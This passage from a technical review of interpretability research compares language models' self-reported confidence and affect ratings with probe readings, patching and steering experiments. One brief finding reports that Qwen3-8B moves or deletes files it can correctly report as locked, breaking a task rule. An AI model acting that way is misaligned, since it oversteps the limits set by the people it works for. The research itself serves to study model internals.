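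A score of 2 means that "locked" is $e^2 \approx 7.4$ times as likely as "unlocked". The score doesn't measure the combined probability of the two words. Probabilities of 0.74 and 0.10 give a score of 2, and so do 0.0074 and 0.0010, although with the second pair the model would almost never write either word. Starting the answer for the model, as Mouseli and Moayedi did with "f is currently", makes it more likely that one of the two words comes next.

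If a model gives probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 to the digits 6, 7 and 8, its expected rating, the probability-weighted average, is

$$6 \times 0.5 + 7 \times 0.3 + 8 \times 0.2 = 6.7$$

The most likely digit is 6. If a tenth of the probability moves from 6 to 8, the expected rating rises to 6.9 but the most likely digit is still 6, so the expected rating carries more information. Martorell and Bianchi measured how widely each kind of score spread over ten bins. Depending on the concept, the entropy was 0.53 to 1.06 bits for the most likely digit and 0.85 to 1.54 bits for the expected rating, out of a possible 3.32.

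They counted a digit with a space or line break before it as the same digit, and they rescaled the ten probabilities to add up to 1. The rescaling changed little, because the digits already had an average of 99.9% of the probability. Because the rating is itself an average, a model that puts half its probability on 2 and half on 8 gets a 5, the same as a model that puts all of it on 5.

Kumaran and colleagues had models choose among ten phrases, from "No chance" (a probability of 0.0 to 0.1) to "Almost certain" (0.9 to 1.0). They made sure that each phrase began with a different token, so one forward pass reveals the choice, and they used the midpoint of the chosen range as the confidence. They also tracked how far the chosen phrase was ahead of the other nine:

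$$\Delta = z_{y^*} - \frac{1}{9}\sum_{k \neq y^*} z_k$$

where $y^*$ is the phrase the model chose when nobody had altered its activations. The chosen phrase changes only when another one overtakes it, whereas $\Delta$ also registers smaller effects.

### Retrieval and computation on demand

Kumaran and colleagues compare two hypotheses about where a model's confidence rating comes from. Under cached retrieval, the model assesses its answer while writing it, stores the assessment, and retrieves it when asked for a rating. Under just-in-time computation, the model assesses its answer only when asked, using the text of the question and answer.

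If the model retrieves a rating, the rating describes a state that existed at some earlier token. The model may lose or distort part of that state before reporting it, but an observer could also read the state with a passive probe at that token, without asking the question. If the model computes the rating on demand, it makes the assessment only because it was asked, so when nobody asks, there is no assessment to influence anything else it does. The rating could still be a good guide to whether the answer is right, but it would not show that the model had doubts while writing.

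A model might also do only part of the computation before it is asked about its confidence. It could store relevant information, such as how familiar a name is, and combine it into a confidence assessment only when asked.

Causal attention makes these ideas testable, because the activation at the token right after the answer cannot depend on a later request for a rating. If changing that activation predictably raises or lowers the rating, the activation already contained something relevant to the rating before the request.

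### Tracing a confidence rating through Gemma 3 27B

This experiment concerns a state that the model may form by itself, whereas some experiments plant a concept in a model and ask about it. Kumaran and colleagues mainly tested Gemma 3 27B, which has 62 layers, on trivia questions, and it answered 77.4% of them correctly. Their prompt contains a question, the model's earlier answer, a newline, the ten phrases with instructions, and finally the word "Confidence" and a colon. The model's next token begins the rating.

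They changed activations at the newline and at the final colon, and used the token right after the newline as a control. Unlike an ordinary conversation, the prompt opens by saying that it will show a question and an answer the model gave previously, which might itself encourage the model to assess the answer.

The researchers steered the model with a direction for confidence, computed as the difference in mean activations between the 25 trials with the highest ratings and the 25 with the lowest. The model had answered all 50 questions correctly, so the direction does not simply separate right answers from wrong ones. Adding it at the newline raised the ratings, and subtracting it lowered them. The effect was largest at layers 21 to 25 for the newline and at layers 30 to 35 for the final colon. Steering had no effect at the control token or at the colon just before the answer, where the model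 chooses its first answer token. We would expect this order of layers if the model stores an assessment at the newline and later moves it to the final colon.

**Patching.** They then removed the information about the answer by replacing the input vectors of the answer's tokens with averages from other trials. Confidence fell to the lowest phrase. Next they restored the original activation at one token and one layer, and measured how much of the loss this undid:

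$$\text{recovery} = \frac{M_{\text{patched}} - M_{\text{corrupt}}}{M_{\text{clean}} - M_{\text{corrupt}}} \times 100\%$$

If a rating of 0.85 fell to 0.05 and restoring one activation brought it back to 0.25, the recovery would be 25%. Restoring the newline at layer 25 recovered 24.3% of the lost confidence, and restoring the control token recovered −1.4%. Restoring the final colon in the late layers recovered almost all of it, as expected, because the model converts the colon's activation directly into the rating.

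Noising tests whether a rating depends on an activation, whereas patching tests whether the activation is enough to restore the rating. The researchers left the answer unchanged and replaced the activation at a single token with an average over 50 high-confidence and 50 low-confidence trials. This partly disrupted the ratings at the newline, most of all at layer 25, and at the final colon from about layer 30. It had no effect at the control token.

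The newline might hold information about the answer's content, so any change there could disrupt the rating. To test this, Kumaran and colleagues moved newline activations between trials of similar length. An activation from a low-confidence trial lowered the rating of a high-confidence answer, and one from a high-confidence trial raised the rating of a low-confidence answer. Both effects were larger than when the two trials had similar confidence, and they peaked at layer 26.

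This is the best evidence that the newline holds information about confidence in particular. It doesn't fully establish whether that information is a finished assessment or only the inputs to one. If the newline held only the familiarity of the topic, and the model later used this to compute a rating, the swap would also move the rating in the expected direction.

**Attention blocking.** The last experiment blocked some tokens from attending to others and counted how often the first token of the rating changed. It used the full prompt with ten phrases and a short prompt. The short prompt asks for a digit from 0 to 9, so it has few tokens between the newline and the final colon.

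| Prompt | Blocked connection | Ratings changed |
|---|---|---|
| Short | Final colon reading the control token | about 10% |
| Short | Final colon reading the question and answer | about 10% |
| Short | Final colon reading the newline | about 21%, at layers 30–36 |
| Short | Newline reading the answer | about 20%, at layers 22–28 |
| Full | All later tokens reading the newline | 20% |
| Full | All later tokens reading the answer | 70% |
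| Full | All later tokens except the newline reading the answer | 40% |

In the short prompt, the information for the rating moves from the answer to the newline, then a few layers later from the newline to the final colon. Stopping the colon from reading the question and answer directly changes no more ratings than the control does. Kumaran and colleagues conclude that this rules out just-in-time computation.

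The evidence supports that conclusion only for the final colon. The instructions between the newline and the colon are also part of the request, and their tokens can attend to the answer. In the full prompt, allowing only the newline to attend to the answer still changed 40% of the ratings, so other tokens must also carry information from the answer to the rating. Some of the assessment could happen at those tokens, after the request has begun. Blocking can also miss information that passed between two tokens at earlier layers, so Kumaran and colleagues advise caution about its null results.

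### What else goes into the rating

The model's stored assessment seems to contain more than how probable its answer tokens were. Kumaran and colleagues tested six summaries of those probabilities, including the average and the minimum. Together, the summaries explained 10% of the variance in the ratings, and activations at the newline explained a further 38%.

A model may form its confidence at different points depending on the task. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) studied the same model on multiple-choice questions and found confidence at the last token before the answer. Activations there explained 27% more of the variance in the model's ratings than the probabilities of the options did. Activations at the last token of the question, before the options appeared, predicted almost nothing. When a question comes with options, a model can probably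 compare them before choosing, whereas it has to write an answer to an open question before it can assess that answer.

Information can be decodable at a token without being used there. Probes could decode confidence even at the control token, where changing the activation did not affect the rating.

Retrieval probably isn't the whole explanation. Restoring the newline recovered only about a quarter of the confidence, though the damaged answer tokens were still affecting every other position. Kumaran and colleagues call retrieval the dominant mechanism, not the only one. They found similar patching and swap results in Qwen 2.5 7B and in Magistral Small 24B, a model that reasons in writing before it answers. But in Magistral, replacing the newline's activation with an average had no more effect than replacing the control token's. Information about confidence had spread through the written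 reasoning, so the model could apparently get it elsewhere.

*Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) identifies a small circuit that raises the model's stated confidence, and reports that intervening on it makes the confidence ratings match accuracy better. A rating may therefore combine an assessment stored earlier with an increase that the circuit adds later. If the increase were the same for every answer, the ratings would still rank answers correctly, but answers rated 90% would be correct less than 90% of the time.

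### Answers and probes in the file task

A model may routinely assess its own answers, but it has less reason to keep track of whether each file is locked. Mouseli and Moayedi studied what happens when a model is asked about the locks. The table lists the AUROCs of 0.99 and 0.28 for Qwen3-8B's answers without reasoning alongside those of the other readings.

| Reading | Written value current | Written value outdated |
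|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, answer without reasoning | 0.99 | 0.28 |
| Qwen3-8B, answer after its own reasoning | 0.99 | 0.77 |
| Qwen3-8B, probes | 0.83–0.97 | 0.47–0.69 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, answer without reasoning | 0.85 | 0.56 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, answer after its own reasoning | 0.89 | 0.56 |

Without reasoning, Qwen3-8B largely repeats the last value stated in the history. Mouseli and Moayedi confirmed this by rewriting every visible statement of a file's lock to the opposite value. For the file beta.log, the AUROC against the true state fell from 0.93 to 0.17. Reasoning helped Qwen3-8B a great deal with outdated values but did not help Qwen3.5-9B.

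The range for the probes covers different files and layers. The probes read the activations at the last token of the prompt, before the model writes anything. They are less consistently biased towards the old value than the model's answers, but they don't recover the new value well either. Probing therefore doesn't solve the problem here, and the current lock value may not be in the activations at that token in any form a linear probe can find.

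Even where the probes succeed, on current values, they may do no better than a classifier that sees only weighted word counts from the transcript. Mouseli and Moayedi compared a set of probes with such a classifier using balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on locked files and the accuracy on unlocked ones. The probes scored 0.79 and the classifier 0.77, a difference small enough to be due to chance. A rule that returns the last value written for the file scored 0.76, and replaying the history scored 1.00.

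The pairs of histories that differ only in a file's starting lock value, which is then flipped once, help separate these explanations. The word-count classifier can use only the opening word, which the flip makes wrong, so it ranked none of Qwen3-8B's 122 pairs correctly. A probe at layer 8 ranked 11% of them correctly, and a probe at layer 20 ranked 51%, which is about chance. On pairs without a flip, these probes ranked 91% and 85% correctly. So the early layers mostly reflect the written value. By the middle layers, the probes' rankings after a flip no longer match the written value, but they don't reliably match the current value either.

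### Where the answer and the action get the lock value

To see which tokens an answer depends on, Mouseli and Moayedi used pairs of histories that differ in one word, the starting value of a log file's lock. The rest of each history doesn't mention that lock. They ended each history once with the question about the lock, scored by $s_f$, and once with "CMD:", a cue for the next command, scored by the log-probability of moving the file.

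They then ran the unlocked version, replaced the activations at one layer and one group of tokens with those from the locked version, and calculated the recovered fraction

$$R = \frac{x_{\text{patched}} - x_{\text{unlocked}}}{x_{\text{locked}} - x_{\text{unlocked}}}$$

where $x$ is the score. Suppose $s_f$ is −4 in the unlocked version and 6 in the locked version. If copying the activations of the question's tokens raises it from −4 to 2, then $R = 6/10 = 0.6$, and those tokens at that layer carry much of the difference.

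In Qwen3-8B, copying the question's tokens recovered up to 0.72 of the difference in the answer. Copying the history, apart from the word that differed, recovered at most 0.19 of that difference but up to 0.57 of the difference in the action. Qwen3.5-9B showed the same contrast, with corresponding values of 0.75, 0.06 and 0.39.

The contrast also appeared when the lock had flipped once. In 53 of Qwen3-8B's 122 pairs, the answer and the action both clearly followed the outdated value. The table shows what transmitted this error.

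| Output and copied tokens | Layer 6 | Layer 12 | Layer 16 | Layer 20 | Layer 24 | Layer 28 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action, rest of the history | 0.15 | 0.31 | 0.62 | 0.81 | 0.42 | 0.32 |
| Answer, rest of the history | 0.08 | 0.20 | 0.21 | −0.01 | −0.05 | −0.17 |
| Answer, question's tokens | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.24 | 0.74 | 0.12 | 0.03 |

The answer depends on the history, but the information reaches it through the question's tokens. The question has the same words in both versions, so its activations can differ between the two runs only because attention has carried information over from the history. An earlier patching experiment on Qwen3-8B, on pairs without a flip, shows this happening. Up to layer 14, the token that states the lock value had the largest effect on the answer. From layer 16 to layer 22, the question's tokens had the largest effect, and after that the final token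 did. Once the activations at the question's tokens contain the fact, changing the history makes little difference.

This is closer to computation on demand than what Kumaran and colleagues found for confidence, because the gathering happens at tokens that exist only when someone asks. Without written reasoning, though, the model computes little and mostly looks up a written value, failing to apply the flip.

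When the model acts, it has no question in which to gather the fact, and some of the information it uses is already spread through the history. In a related experiment, Mouseli and Moayedi copied activations at later mentions of the file's name, which never state whether the file is locked. At layer 20 of Qwen3-8B, this recovered 0.15 more of the difference in the action than copying activations at the same number of mentions of other files. The model had apparently attached the lock value to the name when it reappeared. Only about a quarter of the pairs contained such a mention, so this can be only part of the explanation.

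The comparison between answer and action isn't perfectly even. The question and the start of its answer take up 38 tokens, so the model has far more places to gather the fact than it has in the short command cue. The answer is scored on one word and the command on three tokens. Mouseli and Moayedi patched each group of tokens separately, so the fractions need not add up to 1.

A test at the last token of the prompt gives a further reason to separate the model's action from its answer about a lock. A direction built from the lock value's effect on the action recovered most of that effect, while directions built for the answer recovered at most 0.02 of it. An observer could therefore find and change the direction that controls the answer with almost no influence on the action.

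### From an answer to an action

Even a correct answer may not predict what the model does. Mouseli and Moayedi placed an accurate table of every file's lock and location just before the command. Qwen3-8B's answers about the locks then had an AUROC of 1.00, but it broke the rule in 32 of its 101 attempts to move or delete a file. It broke the rule in 21 of 43 attempts without the table, and in 3 of 52 with its own reasoning. The table lowered the rate of violations per attempt, but their number rose because the model also tried more moves and checked fewer files. The model had to connect the right value to the rule as well as have it available.

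A model's confidence ratings predict what it does next better than they predict whether its answer is correct. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026), eight models answered questions and rated their confidence. In a separate step, each model saw its answer again and chose whether to give it to a user or say "I don't know". Across 46 combinations of model, dataset and prompt, the AUROC of the ratings averaged 0.16 higher for predicting this choice than for predicting correctness.

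If a model withholds every answer whose confidence falls below some threshold, its confidence ratings will predict very well whether it withholds an answer, even if they contain only a noisy estimate of correctness. Kumaran therefore took the four models that had not reasoned in writing and removed from their ratings whatever the probabilities of the answer options could explain. What remained still predicted whether the model withheld its answer (median AUROC 0.64) but no longer predicted whether the answer was correct (0.49). So the ratings contain some information about the model's readiness to stand by an answer, separate from whether the answer is right.

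In Gemma 4 31B, a probe at the token right after the answer predicted whether the model would later choose to withhold that answer, with an AUROC of about 0.94, before the model had seen any mention of withholding. A probe for correctness at the same token reached only about 0.66. Steering along a direction for stated confidence also changed how often the model withheld its answer. Here the confidence rating and the choice appear to draw on a shared state that was in place before either question. However, the choice is itself a reply to a question about the same answer, so it has more in common with a confidence rating than moving a file has with reporting a lock.

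An answer is good evidence that the model can produce a certain value when asked. Treating it as evidence about the state behind an action requires some reason to think that the answer and the action depend on the same information. For example, a change to the activations might shift both, or the answers might predict actions across many cases. Gemma 4's confidence ratings have both kinds of support. Qwen3-8B's answers about locks have neither, since the directions that change the answers barely affect the commands, and the model moves files that it can correctly report as locked. Even when the answer and the action depend on the same information, asking can affect the measurement. Martorell and Bianchi found that a rating question shifts the probe score for the state it asks about.

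## What an added question changes and what it leaves alone

Because each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens, an added question can change activations only at its own tokens and the tokens after it. How much the question disturbs a reading therefore depends on where it appears in the text.

### Three places for a question

Suppose an observer wants to know how interested a model is at the third turn of the conversation about moving to a new city. If the observer asks the model right after its third reply, a passive probe gives all three replies the same scores as it would without the question.

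A question at the start of the conversation, such as an instruction for the model to rate its interest after every reply, can change every activation that follows. This is true even if the observer feeds in the same three replies word for word, because the model processes them with the question in its context. If the model writes new replies, the words may change too, because a model told to rate its interest may write in a more attentive tone.

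An added question doesn't always have a large effect. Martorell and Bianchi cite an experiment by Hefan Zhang and colleagues (2026) in which a multiple-choice prompt also asked for a confidence rating. Removing that request barely changed the probabilities that instruction-tuned models gave to the answers. Their activations could still have differed in ways that did not affect the choice.

An observer can also ask after the third reply and leave the question and its answer in the conversation. The question can't affect the first three replies, but it can affect those from the fourth on because they come after it. If the observer asks after every turn, the model gives its tenth rating with the nine earlier ones in its context and may stay close to them. Martorell and Bianchi also point to studies in which self-reports changed with the framing and history of a conversation.

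### What a discarded branch protects

Asking a question in a discarded branch of the conversation keeps it out of later turns. Martorell and Bianchi generated all their conversations beforehand. For each turn, they took the conversation up to the model's reply, added one question, recorded the result, and never put the question or the answer back. They asked 18 questions per turn, each in its own branch from the same point, so no question could influence another.

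Asking the question in a branch that is later deleted keeps it out of the original conversation, but the question still affects the rating. The model computes the rating from the activation at the token where the answer begins, and that activation depends on both the conversation and the question.

A question about a model's earlier state can still affect the activations read after it. *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026), which concerns pain states that experimenters inject into a model's activations, includes a question asking the model to attend to its internal state "as it was while processing that message". The model can do so only from later tokens, after it has also read that researchers may have altered its activations. The eleven answer options include pain, fear, the ocean and bread, so a probe for any of these could respond to the list itself if it is read after the question.

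Asking a question in a branch could still measure the model's state well if the question barely changed that state, or if the answer still reflected the state before the question. Martorell and Bianchi tested both possibilities.

### Four concepts and four reading positions

Besides interest, they studied wellbeing (sad or happy), focus (distracted or focused) and impulsivity (planning or impulsive). With eight models, this gives 32 combinations of model and concept. They built each probe the same way as the one for interest, from replies to 20–24 neutral questions under two opposite system prompts.

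The method was the difference of means, with each coordinate of the difference divided by how much that coordinate varied within the two groups. In Gemma 3, a single coordinate has a very large share of the variance, and without the division, the separation between the groups vanished or reversed over whole ranges of layers.

They chose the layer where the probe best separated 40 short texts it had not been trained on. The gap between the two groups was 1.54 to 6.29 standard deviations. These figures are somewhat inflated because they come from the same texts used to choose the layer.

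Three further checks did not involve ratings:

- **Steering.** They steered pairs of replies in opposite directions along each probe and had another model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, judge which reply sounded happier, more interested, and so on. It was right 63% to 97% of the time, with a median of 82%, where guessing gives 50%.
- **Instructed replies.** With the instructions to sound happy, sad and so on deleted, the scores of the replies differed in the expected direction in all 32 combinations and significantly in 31. The exception was interest in Qwen 2.5 7B.
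- **Single tokens.** They had trained the probes on averages over whole replies but needed to read them at single tokens too. The score at the token that opens a reply had a typical correlation of 0.32 to 0.45 with the average over that reply, depending on the concept. For interest, it was negative in two models, LLaMA 3.2 1B and Gemma 3 12B.

These checks support the probes, but each probe comes from only one pair of system prompts. Noël's results on evaluation awareness suggest that another pair could have produced a rather different direction. The prompts were also not parallel across concepts, because Martorell and Bianchi adjusted them on one model until they produced the intended behaviour.

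They then read each probe at four positions.

| Reading | Where the score comes from | Latest message the model has seen |
|---|---|---|
| Reply start | Token that opens the reply | The user's message |
| Pre-question | Average over the reply | The reply itself |
| Next turn | Token that opens the following reply | The user's real next message |
| Post-question | Token that opens the answer to the question | The rating question |

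The next-turn reading is the most useful comparison for the post-question reading, because both come from a token that opens a model message and both follow the same conversation up to the last user message. Comparing the post-question reading with the average over the reply would mix the effect of the question with the difference between reading one token and averaging over many.

### The size and direction of the shift

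Martorell and Bianchi defined the displacement as

$$\Delta = \frac{\bar{s}_{\text{post}} - \bar{s}_{\text{next}}}{\mathrm{SD}(s_{\text{next}})}$$

where $\bar{s}_{\text{post}}$ and $\bar{s}_{\text{next}}$ are the average post-question and next-turn scores. Suppose the next-turn scores for interest average 0.2, with an SD of 0.1, and the average score after the question is 0.51. The displacement is then

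$$\Delta = \frac{0.51 - 0.2}{0.1} = 3.1$$

In the experiment, the median displacement was also 3.1 standard deviations, ignoring the sign. If the next-turn scores follow a bell curve, only about one in a thousand lies that far above the average. So a typical score after the question would be very unusual in the ordinary course of the conversation.

This number depends on which scores' SD is used as the unit. In the median combination, the scores after the question were only a fifth as spread out as the next-turn scores. In the example, their SD would be 0.02, so the same shift of 0.31 would equal 15.5 SDs.

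The median displacement was again 3.1 SDs when the question didn't mention happiness or interest. Martorell and Bianchi measured this with a matched neutral question, which asked the model to rate how long its last response was. The question had the same template, the same scale from 0 to 9 and the same instruction to output only a number.

Two medians of absolute values can be equal even if the questions have opposite effects. If the average score after the length question in the example were −0.11, its displacement would be −3.1, the same size as before but in the other direction. To isolate the effect of content, one has to subtract the displacements with their signs:

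$$\Delta_{\text{interest}} - \Delta_{\text{length}} = \frac{\bar{s}_{\text{post, interest}} - \bar{s}_{\text{post, length}}}{\mathrm{SD}(s_{\text{next}})}$$

The next-turn average cancels when one question's score is subtracted from the other's, so the difference doesn't depend on what the user actually said next. With a score of 0.51 after the interest question and 0.48 after the length question, the content would account for 0.3 SDs of the shift, and what the two questions have in common would account for the other 2.8. With a score of −0.11 after the length question, the content would make a difference of 6.2 SDs.

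The signed averages over the eight models show that the two questions had nearly the same effect:

| Concept | After the question about the concept | After the length question | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wellbeing | −2.81 | −2.85 | +0.04 |
| Interest | −5.27 | −5.23 | −0.04 |
| Focus | −1.10 | −1.44 | +0.34 |
| Impulsivity | +2.96 | +2.74 | +0.22 |

These averages conceal differences between models. The question about focus lowered the focus score by 4.7 SDs in LLaMA 3.2 1B and raised it by 3.8 in Gemma 3 27B. Within any one model, though, the two questions moved each score in the same direction, and their displacements never differed by more than about 1 SD. The content of a question therefore does have some effect, but a much smaller one than the rest of the question. (Researchers can also use the shift that a particular question causes as a signal in its own right.)

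The instruction to output only a number may cause much of the common shift. The system prompt for boredom told the model to keep its responses minimal, and the one for impulsivity asked for little deliberation. A single digit is a minimal response, so being about to write one would lower the interest score and raise the impulsivity score, as happened on average. Martorell and Bianchi used the same template for all their questions, so this explanation can't be tested with their data. A rating question that allowed a full sentence in reply would help test it.

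The added question changed which conversations scored high, so an observer can't recover the original scores by subtracting a constant, as they could if the question had raised every score by 0.31. Reply-start scores in one turn and the next, with no rating question in between, had a median correlation of 0.50. The correlation between post-question and next-turn scores was only 0.12, or 0.15 after the length question.

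### What the rating follows

Martorell and Bianchi then checked which of the readings the rating agrees with. They removed the average trend over the ten turns and measured how many SDs higher the rating was when the probe score was one SD higher. The table gives averages over the eight models.

| Probe reading | Wellbeing | Interest | Focus | Impulsivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reply start | 0.14 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
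| Pre-question | 0.11 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Next turn | 0.04 | −0.02 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| After the length question | 0.07 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Post-question | 0.33 | 0.27 | 0.09 | 0.09 |

The rating agrees best with the probe score that its own question produces, read at the token from which the model produces the rating. Using a single token can't alone explain this, because agreement is low at the start of the reply, where the reading also comes from one token. The large shift common to all questions doesn't explain it either, because agreement is also low after the length question.

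Before the question, 13 of the 32 combinations had a significant positive association, and in these the probe explained an average of 2.0% of the variance in the ratings. After the question, 19 combinations had one, and the average was 13.6%. Including only the significant combinations inflates both averages. Across all 32, the probe explained 1.0% before the question and 8.4% after it. The strongest association, 0.88, was in LLaMA 3.1 8B for interest, but most were far weaker.

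The ratings and probe scores also had different trends over the conversation. From the first turn to the tenth, the average ratings of wellbeing, interest and focus rose by 0.46 to 0.86 points, while the pre-question probe scores for the same concepts fell by 0.33 to 0.63 SDs. Both measures rose only for impulsivity.

Mismatched timing explains little of why the association is weak before the question. The rating question asks how interested the model is "right now", while the pre-question score describes the reply it has just written, so Martorell and Bianchi also asked how the model had felt while writing its last response. The association with the pre-question score rose only from 0.03 to between 0.07 and 0.08 for interest, focus and impulsivity, and did not clearly change for wellbeing. (The 0.03 for interest differs slightly from the table because it comes from a statistical model fitted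 to both ratings together.)

Some of the model's earlier state remains after the question is added. Across conversations, the correlation between the rating and the post-question score was 0.14 at the first turn and averaged 0.30 over the last four. If the question had entirely replaced the earlier state, the correlation would not have changed with the length of the conversation.

### How specific the rating is

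A rating of interest should agree more with the interest probe than with the probes for other concepts. Martorell and Bianchi read all four probes after each question and compared how strongly each was associated with the rating. The probe for the rated concept had the strongest association in only 9 of the 32 combinations, while choosing one of the four probes at random would be right in 8 on average. In LLaMA 3.1 8B, the wellbeing rating had an association of 0.77 with the interest probe and 0.10 with the wellbeing probe.

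Overlap between the probes seems to explain little of this. The probes pointed in varied directions, with cosines between them ranging from −0.45 to 0.54, and the cosine between two probes explained only about 3% of the variation in how strongly a rating followed the other concept's probe. The correlation between the two probes' scores after the question explained about 11%.

Ratings of different concepts at the same turn had an average correlation of 0.23, compared with −0.10 for the pre-question probe scores. Ratings of wellbeing, interest and focus tended to rise and fall together, as one would expect if they partly reflected the model's general impression of how well the conversation was going.

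A question about the user's state had a similar effect on the answer. The association between the model's ratings of itself and of the user was 0.27 to 0.38, depending on the concept. Between its ratings of itself and of "the assistant", arguably the same subject, it was 0.31 to 0.44. For focus, the self-rating was closer to the rating of the user than to the rating of "the assistant". These results make it hard to treat a number as a description of the assistant in particular, as do the emotion directions that Sofroniew and colleagues found for whoever is speaking.

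Larger models did somewhat better. Their ratings of different concepts were less alike, and their self-ratings were more distinct from their ratings of the user. The displacement also shrank with each doubling of size, by 0.28 SDs in the LLaMA models and 0.11 in the Gemma models. But the association with the pre-question score didn't improve, and the ratings didn't become more specific to their own probes. These trends rest on three LLaMA and four Gemma models, so they are a poor basis for predictions about much larger ones.

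### Where steering affects the rating

The ratings can depend on the probe directions even though the associations are weak. Martorell and Bianchi steered the models along the probe for the rated concept while keeping the conversation's wording the same. The rating changed significantly in the expected direction in 25 of the 32 combinations and in the opposite direction in 2. On average, switching from negative to positive steering raised the wellbeing rating by 2.1 points and the other ratings by 0.9 to 1.0.

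Adding any large vector might change a rating, so a control experiment steered the two smallest LLaMA models along 20 random directions of the same length. Steering along the probe direction had a larger effect than any of the random directions in four of eight comparisons, three of them in LLaMA 3.2 3B. In LLaMA 3.2 1B, steering along the interest probe raised the interest rating by 0.70 points, while one random direction changed it by 3.83 points. The evidence that the effect is specific to the probe direction is therefore mixed.

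In that experiment, the researchers steered at every token, before and after the question, so the results can't show which steering mattered. They tested the two separately in LLaMA 3.2 3B. The table shows how many points the rating changed between negative and positive steering.

| Tokens steered | Wellbeing | Interest | Focus | Impulsivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.46 | 0.65 | 2.75 | 1.54 |
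| Conversation before the question | −0.01 | 0.02 | 0.81 | 0.04 |
| Last reply only | −0.01 | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.00 |
| Question and start of the answer | 0.47 | 0.64 | 1.86 | 1.36 |

Steering the last reply changed its probe score by 9 to 16 times the usual standard deviation but hardly affected the rating. This is better evidence than a low correlation because the experimenters changed the earlier state directly. If the model's rating of its interest depended on the interest direction at the reply, such a large change should have affected it. For focus, the conversation before the question did affect the rating, though the last reply alone did not.

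The test covers one small model and one direction per concept. The model could still have used the words of the reply, which steering did not alter, or information about the reply that lies along other directions.

### Other explanations for the agreement after the question

After the question, the probe may agree with the rating because it detects the number the model is about to output. The post-question activation belongs to the same forward pass that produces the digit, and by the probe's layer the model may already have partly computed whether that digit will be high or low. Martorell and Bianchi acknowledge this possibility. The weak association after the length question fits this explanation, because in that branch the model is about to output a number about length.

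The result would also fit a real change in the model's state. A question about interest might cause the model to assess the conversation, and that assessment might then show up in both the probe score and the rating. The existing data can't separate the two explanations, because a higher digit goes with a higher probe score in all four questions. Asking how bored the model is would reverse the scale. If the probe tracks interest, its score should fall as the boredom rating rises, but if it tracks the size of the number the model is about to give, the two should rise together.

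Under either explanation, agreement between the rating and the post-question probe is poor evidence about the state before the question. Both come from a context that includes the question, so they could agree with each other and still differ from a probe reading taken before it was added.

Other features of the experiment limit how far the results extend:

- **Wording.** Each concept had one question on one scale, and all questions used the same template. Another format could cause a smaller shift or produce ratings that follow the earlier state better.
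- **Compression.** Compressing the models to 4 bits affected the readings at every position, so it doesn't by itself explain why the association is higher after the question, but it could have weakened the model's ability to retrieve an earlier state.
- **No written reasoning.** The models had to answer with a number at once. Reasoning might help a model assess an earlier reply, as it helped Qwen3-8B with outdated locks, although it would also add many more tokens between the state and the rating.
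- **Short exchanges.** A system prompt limited the model to five sentences per reply, and a simulated user wrote one to four. Longer conversations with real users could produce stronger states.

The pre-question probe may also be the weaker of the two instruments. The checks show that it registers happiness or interest when a prompt calls for them. Ordinary replies about houseplants and faucet repair differ much less, and the probe may be too crude to rank them correctly. Ranking errors would lower its association with any rating, even a perfect one. They could partly explain the drop from 0.27 to 0.02 for interest, although the steering results in LLaMA 3.2 3B don't depend on how well the probe ranks ordinary replies.

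### Confidence ratings and affect ratings

Kumaran and colleagues found that a model's confidence rating depends on information stored before anyone asks for the rating. This seems to conflict with these results, but the two studies differ in several ways that could explain the discrepancy.

The studies concern different states. A model can learn during training to track how reliable an answer is, because this helps it decide whether to hedge or correct itself. It is less clear why a model would keep a running assessment of its interest in a conversation about birdsong. If it has no such assessment, asking about its interest can only cause it to make one.

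The researchers also looked in different places. Kumaran and colleagues found stored confidence at a single token, the newline after the answer. Martorell and Bianchi averaged over the tokens of the reply and left out the tokens that mark the beginning and end of a message. Their average would miss any summary the model stored at the marker after the reply. An average over a hundred words would also dilute anything present at only a few of them.

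The directions also come from different contrasts. The confidence direction comes from the ratings, so it likely captures whatever the model uses to produce them. The interest direction comes from instructed replies and may capture tone instead. A model could use one internal representation to write in an interested tone and another to rate its interest.

The steering experiment in LLaMA 3.2 3B weakens the point about position, since steering the whole conversation before the question had almost no effect on three of the four ratings. It leaves the points about concept and direction open. One could test them by building a direction for interest from conversations with high and low ratings, and then swapping activations at the end of the reply between conversations, as Kumaran and colleagues did with answers. For now, the two sets of results are compatible, because confidence ratings can draw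 on a state from before the question, while ratings of interest in these models may not.

### Self-rated sentiment in developers' assessments

Anthropic uses both kinds of measurement in its welfare assessments. For Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of one underlying model, it applied emotion probes to automated interviews in which the model discussed its circumstances (*System Card*, 2026). Its earlier assessment of Claude Mythos Preview also paired interviews with emotion probes. According to Martorell and Bianchi, self-rated sentiment correlated at most moderately with the probe readings, and Anthropic read the probes only after the question.

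In their own experiment, that was where rating and probe agreed best, so a moderate correlation there doesn't show whether the ratings describe the state before the question. Anthropic's models are probably far larger than 27 billion parameters, and nobody has published a pre-question comparison for them.

Whether the missing comparison is a problem depends on what the interview is for. A model asked for its view of being deprecated may not have been processing anything about deprecation before the question. If Anthropic wants to know how the model reacts to the topic, the state after the question is the right one to measure, and the shift the question causes is part of the reaction. If it wants to know the model's state during ordinary work, it needs readings taken during that work.

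The results for Claude Opus 5 suggest that a model's self-reports can differ from the affect it shows elsewhere. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that the model's self-rated sentiment in interviews is among the highest and most consistent of any model the company has evaluated. Its affect in training, deployment and behavioural audits is neutral to mildly positive, much like that of earlier models. The interviews and the other assessments use different methods, which may explain the gap. Opus 5 often states in interviews that it can't introspect reliably, and Mythos 5 repeatedly asked Anthropic to check its self-reports against evidence of its internal states.

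Text placed before an interview question can change the probe readings too. *fable and mythos model welfare*, a commentary on the Mythos 5 assessment, reports that probe scores for joy and tranquillity rose, and those for sadness and fear fell, when Anthropic introduced the question as part of an interview by its model welfare team. The introduction comes before the question, so it can alter every activation at which the probes are read. The model may have been in a better state, or the probes may have responded to a polite greeting and the word "welfare". An equally polite introduction from a team with an unrelated purpose would help distinguish these explanations, as the question about response length did for the rating questions.

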